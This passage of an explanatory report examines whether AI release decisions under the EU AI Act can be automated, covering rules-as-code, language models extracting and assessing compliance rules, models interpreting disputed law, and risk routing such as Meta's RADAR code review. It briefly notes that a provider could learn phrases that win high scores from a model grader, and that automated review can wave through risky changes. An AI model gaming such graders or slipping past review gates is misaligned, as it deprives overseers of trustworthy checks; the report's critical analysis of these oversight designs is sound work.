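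                     AND does not profile people
```

The readings can lead to different results for the original payslip tool. Suppose it only copies figures but often drops a digit from handwritten payslips, and the lender refuses people as a result. Under the first reading the tool is exempt because copying figures is a narrow procedural task, but under the second it may be high-risk.

Article 6 requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Examples help most with systems that closely resemble them, so the lender would still have to decide whether a payslip reader with an "irregular income" label is closer to a copying tool or to a credit score. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment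 before putting the system on the market, so the lender needs a written reason as well as a completed form.

### When the law changes

Even a correct reading can go out of date. Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules for listed uses such as credit assessment were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which led to a postponement until December 2, 2027.

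Suppose the lender wrote this rule in 2025:

```
DENY release
  IF system is high-risk
  AND date is on or after 2026-08-02
  AND required documents are incomplete
```

In December 2026 this gate would block a credit model for failing duties that do not yet apply. If the lender wants to comply early, it should label the check as company policy. Otherwise its records would show a legal breach that never happened.

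Correcting the date is easy, but applying it is harder for a company that updates its models often. Under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk rules generally cover a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Retraining the same credit model on another quarter's data is probably not a significant change, while replacing it with a different type of model probably is. Adding three new inputs could be either, so the lender would have to interpret another open-textured term to apply the new date.

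A program may also need the old version of a rule after the law changes. Australia changed how it assessed income for benefits on December 7, 2020. In 2023 the agency that pays benefits reported a possible problem, separate from Robodebt, with how it had apportioned income before that date. It paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it sought legal advice, according to Anderson's *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*. To recalculate a debt from 2018, a program needs the law as it stood in 2018. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would evaluate each of an AI agent's actions against the law in force at the time. A release pipeline could do something similar by storing the start and end dates of every legal rule. Someone would still have to notice each change in the law and work out its effect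 on the code.

### The case for writing law as code

In 1986, Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) recounts. Governments and researchers now do similar work called Rules as Code, which includes coding existing laws and drafting new ones as text and code together. Many no longer expect a literal translation. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards methods that treat coding as interpretation.

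One argument for turning law into code is that it exposes questions that readers otherwise miss. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that people have to understand a law much more deeply to formalise it. Even a deadline can require a choice, because a program has to treat "one month after January 31" as either the last day of February or a date in early March. Heydari and Leowald report that work with Catala, a programming language designed for law, uncovered an error in the software that France used to calculate family benefits.

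Catala can also report when a law does not give a single answer. Each rule has a general case and a list of exceptions. Suppose the park charges £10 for parking, £5 for residents and nothing for disabled visitors. If one exception applies, Catala returns its fee, and if none applies, it returns £10. For a disabled resident both exceptions apply, so Catala returns a conflict error instead of choosing a fee. If no rule covers a vehicle, it returns a different error. The council can then decide what to charge before anyone receives a wrong bill.

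A pipeline could treat open texture and ambiguity in a similar way. The coders in the copyright experiment put an asterisk beside terms that needed human interpretation, for example to decide whether a use counts as reporting news. The lender's gate could hold any release that depends on such a term. It could also run both readings of Article 6, accept the classification when they agree and send the system to a lawyer when they differ. This would save the lawyer's time for cases where the choice of reading matters, though it covers only readings that someone has thought of.

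Code works best for settled rules that apply to many cases. Heydari and Leowald argue that deadlines, tax calculations and many eligibility rules leave little room for disagreement, and they propose software that proves each result follows from the coded rules. For open-textured questions, their proposal guarantees only that an argument covers every required step and that the steps connect logically. Such a check could confirm that the lender's assessment of the payslip tool considered profiling, but people could still disagree with the assessment's conclusion.

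Turning law into code takes considerable work. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages of law a day, with a serious risk of burnout. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) counts 1,683 statements of duty, permission or prohibition in the AI Act, and 69 cross-references between its articles. A company can reduce the work by coding only the parts that affect its releases, but it then has to check that it has not left out an exception elsewhere in the Act.

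Proof that a program follows its coded rules cannot show that the rules match the law. Robodebt's calculation would have passed such a test because it divided annual income by 26 correctly, turning $26,000 into $1,000 a fortnight. To find the error, someone had to compare the calculation with the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. A welfare lawyer who saw "annual income ÷ 26" beside a law about fortnightly income could have spotted the error without knowing how to program.

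## Can a language model make the legal judgement?

Writing law as code is slow, skilled work, so companies have good reason to try using a language model for it. A model might extract rules from a policy document, assess whether a system complies with a law, or choose between readings that lawyers dispute. Recent models are useful for extraction and assessment, though someone has to check for errors. But even a model that always predicted the experts' view would have no authority to settle a dispute over what the law means.

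### Extracting rules from a policy

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline called Policy→Tests (P2T) that turns policy documents into structured rules. The pipeline splits a document into paragraphs and can pick out sentences that seem to contain a duty or a prohibition. A language model then fills in a form for each rule, with fields for who must act, the hazard, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence. Another model call checks for faults, such as an exception that contradicts the requirement, and a further call repairs them. The software merges duplicates, and a model labels each rule as testable if it has an objective pass or fail result.

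Datla and colleagues compared the output with rules that people had extracted from the same passages:

| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Rule-bearing passages that P2T found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 55% |
| AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency (part) | 117 | 44% | 71% |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule, on US health records | 77 | 86% | 76% |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75% | 75% |

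P2T did worst on the AI Act, where it found 11 of the 20 passages that contained rules. With so few passages, the true rate could be from about 35% to 75%. Only 17 of the Act's 51 rules were testable, which is unsurprising because the Act uses vague words such as "appropriate".

Finding the right passage is also easier than stating its rule correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the fields in P2T's forms and the human versions averaged only 0.24 for the AI Act and 0.30 for Microsoft's standard. Missed passages probably lower these averages, but such low scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the rules as closely matching human baselines. In a separate comparison, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini raised the share of passages P2T found from 80% to 94% and the similarity from 0.29 to 0.39.

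Datla and colleagues report that P2T can drop qualifiers, miss conditions that appear elsewhere in the document, and blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". A lender's gate could then block a release for not following a recommendation, or pass one that violates a requirement.

P2T lost part of a legal requirement even in a merge that Datla and colleagues present as a success. Article 10 of the AI Act originally let providers use sensitive personal data to correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic records, would not work, and it required them to record why. P2T combined these two requirements into one rule about documentation. A provider could write down a reason and still break the law if synthetic records would have worked.

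Extraction is cheap and fast enough to be worthwhile even if people check the results by hand. Processing the AI Act articles cost about $3.50 and took around an hour, while Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced person would need four to seven hours. The extracted rules can also be useful. When the researchers added three HIPAA rules to an AI assistant, the share of its responses that broke them fell from 34% to 5% on 60 test prompts, though another language model graded the responses.

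A reviewer needs to read the source documents as well as the drafted policy, because someone who reads only the draft can correct a badly worded rule but may not notice a missing one. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) extracted security rules from a company's design documents for two AI applications. Their best model found 53% of the rules that security engineers had written for a human resources tool, and 19% for a security monitoring tool. Engineers reviewed the resulting policies and deployed them after minimal changes.

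### Assessing a system against the AI Act

Once a company knows the rules, it has to decide whether its system meets them. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on this task. Real compliance documents are usually confidential, so the researchers had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, including credit-scoring tools. Each excerpt concerned one article of the AI Act. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and gave the rest subtle faults.

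Three members of a legally trained team of six scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The team consisted of two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a student. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786.

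The researchers gave the models the same excerpts and articles and compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

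Weighted kappa is also 1 for perfect agreement. Its penalty for disagreement grows with the square of the difference, so a one-point difference on this scale counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts.

A one-point difference can change a release decision. If the lender's gate requires a score of 4 and the model gives 4 where the experts gave 3, the gate releases a system that the experts would have held. Overly high scores let faulty systems through, and o3 mini scored more than half the excerpts higher than the experts did. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722.

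### What agreement with a median hides

The sharpest disagreement in the dataset was over whether a credit-scoring system complied with Article 9, which requires risk management. The three annotators scored it 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also answered 5 would get full marks, and the gate would pass the system. Yet one of the three legally trained annotators thought the system very probably broke the law. That annotator may have made a mistake or spotted a flaw the others missed. The lender would want to know which before releasing the system, but the median doesn't show that the annotators disagreed.

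Kappa and alpha also can't be compared directly. The figures of 0.863 and 0.651 don't show that Gemini agrees with lawyers better than they agree with each other, because Gemini was compared with the lawyers' median score, which smooths out individual mistakes. Marino and colleagues ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts, checking whether a model's score was at least as close as one annotator's to the scores of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 against two, and the other seven models against none. So by 2025 the best model could stand in for a member of this panel, at least on short invented documents.

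A real assessment is harder. Compliance experts told the researchers that it often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. The models saw only one document and could not ask questions. The provider also writes that document and could learn which phrases earn a high score.

The experts had little guidance, since no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards were unfinished. A model that matches their median is therefore predicting an educated guess. If a court later adopts the minority view, the model's advice will have been wrong even though its score on this benchmark stays the same.

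### The 2026 challenge

Newer systems do well on direct questions about the Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a challenge with 110 open-ended questions, run by the German company regenold. Five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems took part, and two of the general-purpose systems were built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion in the key.

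The best specialist assistant answered 90% of the questions correctly, and the weakest answered 63%. GPT-5.5 with a simple search of the Act's text reached 89%. In a harder version, a simulated user objected that the answer might be wrong and asked again. This made little difference to the best systems and improved some of the weaker ones. Tone passed in 99% of judgements, so it did not indicate quality.

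The questions that the systems failed most often give reason to doubt the answer key. One asked whether a system is high-risk if it structures or deduplicates information for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act. The key required a clear "no" and specifically rejected "not necessarily". The systems failed this question in 45 of 48 judgements, and the top-scoring assistant was among those that answered "Not necessarily".

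"Not necessarily" is the better answer, because the usual exemption for such tasks does not cover profiling. The sample conversation before each question in the harder version mentions this exception. Answering "no" could lead the lender to skip checking whether its payslip tool's "irregular income" label counts as profiling.

Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria may partly reflect the annotator's preference. One person wrote the key and another reviewed it. A language model graded the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 grades they sampled. But the grading model had instructions never to question the criteria, so this agreement mainly shows that the model applied the key as written.

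The challenge also used the law as it stood on May 1, 2026, before the amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. A system that gave the current dates for those rules would have contradicted the answer key.

### Settling a disputed reading

The payslip tool needs a decision on what "profiling" covers. Some American judges have already asked a language model about a disputed word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", reasoning that such models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

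*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, wording each question in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same conclusion about coverage in all nine wordings. A party to a lawsuit could therefore keep rephrasing the question until it got the answer it wanted.

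The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people. In one dispute, a sculptor's bath cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. With the plainest wording and a cut-off tuned to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%.

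These results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 was the strongest model tested, and several of the others were small or had not been trained to follow instructions. Some of the wordings would also confuse people.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) found much steadier behaviour in newer models. They repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. In the case they used, a passenger hurt in a car accident has suffered pain and other non-economic harm valued at $750,000. Kansas law would cap the award at $250,000 and Nebraska law would not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. In some versions the case is heard in Wyoming, where a rule selects the state where the accident happened. In others it is heard in South Dakota, where a standard selects the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's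 designers took to be the state where both parties lived.

By the designers' definition, the judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions of the case, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's result stayed at 100% when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and asked it to consider sympathy for the parties. Older models did worse, with GPT-4.1 following the law half the time. This experiment is a much narrower test of wording than nine variations on 138 disputes, but it suggests that models are becoming more consistent as they improve.

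But some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of the discretion that South Dakota's standard gives them. Many judges seem to have thought the cap unjust to a badly injured woman. When the standard pointed to Kansas and its cap, only 18% applied Kansas law if the injured passenger was the more sympathetic party, compared with 33% if the driver was. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer, since judges applying it also consider where the accident happened and where the parties' relationship was centred. In another version of the case, one judge chose the state where the accident happened because the car rental and the medical treatment were there too.

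GPT-5's perfect consistency then looks less reassuring, because it chose the same side of an arguable question every time, and someone who saw only its answers would not learn that the question was arguable. An earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), found a similar tendency in GPT-4o. The model agreed with professional judges most of the time, but it followed precedent more strictly than they did and behaved more like law students.

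### Accuracy and authority

The main arguments for using models are cost and consistency. According to estimates that Marino and colleagues cite, an assessment under the AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. A lender that retrains its models every week can't buy one for each release, so a release that a model doesn't assess may not be assessed at all. A model can also apply the same interpretation of the law to every release, while two lawyers might treat identical systems differently.

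Objections to letting a model make the legal judgement are partly about errors and partly about who is entitled to decide. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that asking a model what "landscaping" means assumes that there is one right answer and that the model can supply it. They dispute the first assumption, whereas most critics dispute the second. Judges who choose between plausible readings give reasons under their own names, and the losing side can appeal. If a model makes the choice, the power to settle meaning shifts towards the companies that designed and deployed it, and nobody has to defend the result.

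If a language model could predict the EU Court of Justice's rulings perfectly, only one of the two kinds of objection would remain.

| Objection | Would a perfect predictor remove it? |
|---|---|
| The model misses rules or drops exceptions | Yes |
| Its answer changes with the wording | Yes |
| It is too lenient | Yes |
| The documents it reads are false | No. Someone has to inspect the system itself |
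| Nobody is answerable for the choice of reading | No. The law or the company has to assign that responsibility |
| The people affected cannot challenge the reading | No. They need a procedure and someone with the power to change the decision |

A model's lack of legal authority is a weaker objection if the model only advises. A lawyer's memo doesn't bind a court either, and much legal advice is a prediction of what a court or regulator would do. If a model predicts better than the lender's lawyers, the lender has good reason to consult it. But the lender still needs a person to choose a reading, sign the assessment that Article 6 requires and accept the consequences if a regulator disagrees. The Act places these duties on the provider, whichever adviser it used.

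The objection is much stronger when a court or regulator uses a model to decide what the law means. The court or regulator has to settle the question, and a prediction of its own ruling gives it no independent reason to rule that way. If enough officials relied on such predictions, the models would increasingly be predicting decisions that other models had shaped.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

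A company can use a model to find disputed readings without letting it settle them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, because the inconsistency suggests that the text is unclear. A release gate could do the same with several paraphrases of "narrow procedural task".

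This works only if the model wavers on doubtful cases. GPT-5 never wavered on South Dakota's standard, so a gate that relied on inconsistency would have treated the question as settled. As models become more consistent, the lender will need to ask for the disagreement directly. For the payslip tool, it could ask:

- What is the best argument that this version only performs a narrow procedural task?
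- What is the best argument that the "irregular income" label amounts to profiling?
- Which words in the Act does each argument depend on?
- Which fact about the tool, if it were different, would change the answer?

The lender's lawyer would then receive two arguments and the passages behind them. Asking for both sides also makes it harder for the lawyer to accept the model's first answer without thinking. But a model can produce an opposing argument even when the law is clear, so the lawyer has to judge whether a regulator would take it seriously.

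Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest asking a model to compare a new case with decided examples. Once the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are available, the lender could ask the model which of the guidelines' examples the payslip tool most resembles and how it differs.

The same principle applies to panels of lawyers or models. For the disputed credit-scoring system, a gate could store all three scores and hold the release whenever they fall on both sides of the pass mark. The reviewer would see "1, 5, 5" and the dissenting annotator's reasons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test the design principles they suggest, so it is unclear how often the extra arguments would lead a lawyer to a better decision.

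## How do organisations decide which releases a person must judge?

An organisation that cannot have experts review every release can use risk routing, which sends some releases to a person and lets others through automatically, according to their estimated risk. People can approve a whole class of changes in advance, examine the versions that software flags at the point of release, or review a sample of the system's output afterwards.

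### Approving changes in advance

US regulation of medical devices provides an example of advance approval. A manufacturer that changes an AI model in a device may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. To avoid this, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

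The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. For imaginary software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, they might be:

- Description of modifications: the company will retrain the model every six months on new scans from the types of scanner it already supports.
- Modification protocol: the company will test each version on 2,000 scans that it has never used for training, and release the version only if it finds at least 92% of strokes in every age group.
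- Impact assessment: retraining could make the model better at finding large strokes but worse at finding small ones, so the company will report the two separately.

A gate can apply this plan automatically. It passes a version that finds 93% of strokes in every age group and blocks one that finds 91% in any group. The FDA considered whether 92% was good enough when it authorised the device, so the gate only has to check that a version meets that threshold. A release that passes therefore has approval from a body entitled to give it.

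But the plan has to be narrow. In a 2024 draft covering all medical devices, the FDA wrote that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that are poor candidates for such a plan, including fixes for safety problems and the addition of new patient populations. The stroke company could not use its plan to start scanning children. Even a good plan leaves some questions of interpretation. For example, the company might have to decide whether an upgraded scanner from the same maker is a "type it already supports".

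### When a change is a "substantial modification"

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, sets out the definition. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

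Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider must have determined these changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, adds that the provider must have assessed them. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced a different paragraph of Article 43 and did not change this one.

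The lender's quarterly retraining may not count as continued learning, because the preamble describes systems that adapt automatically. But the lender may not need the exemption if it planned the retraining in its first assessment, because the change then seems to fall outside the definition of a substantial modification.

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but the lender would assess its own. Article 43 of the Act prescribes internal control, with no outside body, for most listed high-risk uses, including credit assessment. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A lender might write that it will "retrain on suitable data as needed", which would cover almost any later change with almost no assessment. A more defensible plan would name the data fields and the type of model, and limit how much accuracy and the differences between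 groups may change. The gate could then check each version against those limits.

CERRE illustrates the doubtful cases with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

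| Change | Reason to call it routine | Reason to call it substantial |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies | The software and its data stay the same | The provider assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | The new data are of the same kind | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | The vendor supplied these settings for customers to use | Different applicants reach the shortlist |
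| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | The purpose stays the same | Predictions may become much more or less accurate |

In each row, the answer depends partly on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. CERRE suggests that regulators publish criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of examples, as EU authorities have done for medical software. It expects case-by-case judgement to remain necessary even then. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, mostly repeats the Act's definition. A group of companies calls that definition vague in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

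If it is unclear whether a change is substantial, treating it as substantial may take less work than it first appears. The concept of a substantial change draws on the EU's general guide to product rules, which does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change does not affect.

Approving changes to one system in advance can also miss effects on another. CERRE describes a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C monitors patients for deterioration on the ward afterwards. System C uses tighter alarm limits for patients whom A rates as high-risk. A's provider then recalibrates it on newer data, within a plan declared in advance, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But if a patient's rating drops from high to low, C loosens that patient's alarm limits, although nobody has tested C with the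 new ratings. The ward could become less safe even if each provider followed its own plan, so somebody at the hospital would have to review the systems together.

### Routing code changes at Meta

When changes haven't been approved in advance, an organisation has to sort them as they reach the gate. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with RADAR, a system that approves some software changes without human review and sends the rest to people. Meta built it because AI tools were producing code faster than engineers could review it. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, the amount of code in each change roughly doubled, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

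RADAR first identifies where a change came from, because different sources face different rules:

| Source | What Meta vets beforehand | Usual risk limit | Does a language model review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | The program itself | None | No |
| AI-generated bulk edits | The configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| An AI coding agent following a standard set of instructions | The instructions' record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% with a strong record | Yes |
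| An engineer | The engineer's role and responsibilities | Safest 5% | Yes |

The first row is another form of advance approval, since people approve the program once and then accept all its edits. The limit is stricter for engineers than for AI agents. This may be because an agent repeats one type of task, so its last thousand edits are good evidence about the next one, while an engineer's changes vary more.

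After identifying the source, RADAR applies eligibility rules. It excludes open-source code, code for which Meta requires additional reviews, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. It also excludes engineers' changes to certain files. A set of instructions for an AI agent must have caused no production incidents (failures in live services) in the previous 60 days. Meta permanently blocks some instructions that have caused incidents or affect sensitive areas.

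A machine-learning model then scores the change's risk, mainly by predicting whether it will cause a production incident. The limits in the table apply to this score. Divisions of Meta can set their own limits, so two identical changes may take different routes.

Next, a language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every part fits a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security flaw or a large structural change sends the code to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often a change with a confidence of 8 turns out to be safe, so it is hard to know how strict this threshold is.

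Fixed checks, such as automated tests, provide the final validation. A bot's change then waits for a set period in which a person can reject it. An engineer's change can go live immediately and be reviewed by a person afterwards, or skip human review if it meets stricter criteria.

### Easy changes cause fewer problems

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's main code. Engineers later reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth of that for other changes. These figures show that automated review can work on a large scale, but not that it is safer than human review, because RADAR selects changes that are already unlikely to cause trouble.

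Suppose engineers reverse 4.5% of difficult changes and 1% of easy ones when people review both. RADAR then takes over the easy changes and reviews them less well, so their reversal rate rises to 1.5%, which is still a third of the rate for difficult changes. The comparison would make RADAR look successful even though automated review had made easy changes 50% more likely to be reversed.

Selection could also account for much of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (0.60 ÷ 0.10), and the others at 0.44 times the average (0.40 ÷ 0.90). Even if the later stages had no effect, the unflagged changes would have about a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate.

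Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. One piece of their evidence avoids this selection problem, since it comes from experts who examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is reassuring, but it relies on opinions formed after the event. Meta could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing a tenth of the changes that RADAR would approve, sending them to human reviewers instead, and comparing them with the rest.

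The evidence on where to set the risk limit is even weaker. Meta relaxed a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without reducing safety. They report an approval rate of 60% after the limit was relaxed but no earlier rate, and their safety figures cover all the changes together, so readers can't tell from these numbers how relaxing the limit affected automation or safety.

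The time saved is also unclear. The paper reports that the median time to complete a change fell by "over 330%", but a length of time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

### When nothing breaks

Meta can record production incidents, train a model on them, and later find out whether a change with a low score caused one. A conflict between values leaves no comparable record. Suppose a developer at the lender lowers the limit for the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.75. The edit is one line long, the tests pass and no service fails. A model trained on incidents would probably rank this among the safest changes of the week, yet the gate would now pass credit models it used to block.

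Collecting more data would not fix the score, because there is no agreed outcome for it to predict. People who disagree about which fairness measure matters most would also disagree about which past decisions were mistakes. Recording every case in which the lender later restored the old limit would not resolve this, since a reversal might only mean that a new manager had different priorities.

RADAR's exclusions suit these decisions better than its score does. RADAR sends accounting code to a person because of its subject, however safe the change looks. The lender could similarly require human review of any release that changes a threshold, the fairness measure, the groups being compared, the model's purpose or the reading of a disputed legal term.

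A list of subjects would still miss some value conflicts, because retraining can shift mistakes from one group to another without changing the rules. The lender could add a trigger based on results, for example holding any version that wrongly refuses fewer people in group B but more in group A. Software can detect that pattern reliably, and a person can then decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

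### Deciding that a case is "novel"

Meta has also automated much of its product risk review, which looks for possible harm to users before a new feature launches. Its questions are closer to the lender's, because they concern matters such as privacy and child safety. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* cited internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. People had previously done almost all of them.

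Under Meta's plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would review some projects, including those with new risks, but the product team would decide whether to request a review. According to NPR, Meta was considering automation even for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

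Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. It gave Fortune a similar statement but neither confirmed nor denied the details, according to Burleigh's *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy* (2025).

In March 2026, Meta published its own account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Michel Protti, the executive responsible for product compliance and privacy. Protti writes that AI fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. According to Protti, AI usually makes a first pass while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on "novel and high-impact cases".

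Both accounts describe human review as the exception, and Protti calls manual processes "the fallback — not the default". The accounts differ on what happens to an ordinary case. NPR described most approvals as involving no human reviewer, whereas Protti says experts are "double checking for accuracy", which could mean checking every case or only a few. Protti doesn't say what share of cases people see or how often the AI misses a risk. Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year, so even a small error rate would affect many products. If it automated 18,000 reviews and wrongly treated 1% of them as routine, 180 products would not get the expert review they needed.

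Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), of the privacy group EPIC, argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI is the wrong tool because it repeats patterns from past reviews and cannot identify new risks. The claim about new risks is too sweeping, since a language model can point out a danger that a product team overlooked. Whether the AI repeats past patterns depends on how Meta built the system. A model trained on past approvals could repeat their leniency. Protti instead describes a system that compares proposals with a library of policies and regulations, which is more likely to miss a harm that no existing policy mentions.

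The harder problem is that deciding whether a release is "novel" itself takes judgement. For example, the lender's payslip tool used to copy payments into a table and now labels some applicants "irregular income". Asked "Does this version create a new kind of risk?", a developer could reasonably answer "no" because the tool reads the same payslips as before, while a lawyer could answer "yes" because the label may count as profiling. They disagree about which differences matter, even though they agree about what the tool does. Software that measures similarity doesn't remove this judgement, because every release resembles earlier ones in some ways and differs in others, and someone must choose which features to compare.

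The person answering may also have a reason to prefer "no", because their team can then launch sooner. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". But Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, argued that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with human checks.

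The lender can rely less on the team's opinion by asking factual questions. For example, the pipeline can compare a release's output with the last version's to check for new fields. The new "irregular income" field would then send the payslip tool to a lawyer, whatever the developer thought of it. This rule would also delay harmless releases, such as one that adds a page number, and it would miss a familiar tool in an unfamiliar setting, such as the same payslip reader at a company that screens tenants.

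The lender could find out how often its routing fails by giving reviewers a random selection of releases that went through as routine, without telling them how the team had answered the routing questions. If the reviewers would have wanted to see 8 out of 100, the questions need revising.

### Checking a sample after release

Organisations must also choose what to review after release. The company behind the advisory chatbot in Paul and Nandy's audit had people review 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or about 0.4%. Whether 50 is enough depends on what the company wants to find out.

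One aim is to notice that something is wrong. If a share *p* of the answers is faulty and reviewers read *n* answers chosen at random, then:

```
chance of seeing at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If 5% of answers are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty answer. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 answers, so the company was close. However, a day with no faults among the 50 answers is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a fault rate of nearly 6%, or about 700 faulty answers a day.

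A different aim is to estimate the fault rate. The usual formula for the sample size uses the margin of error *e*, and assumes a rate of 50% because that requires the largest sample:

```
n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / e²
```

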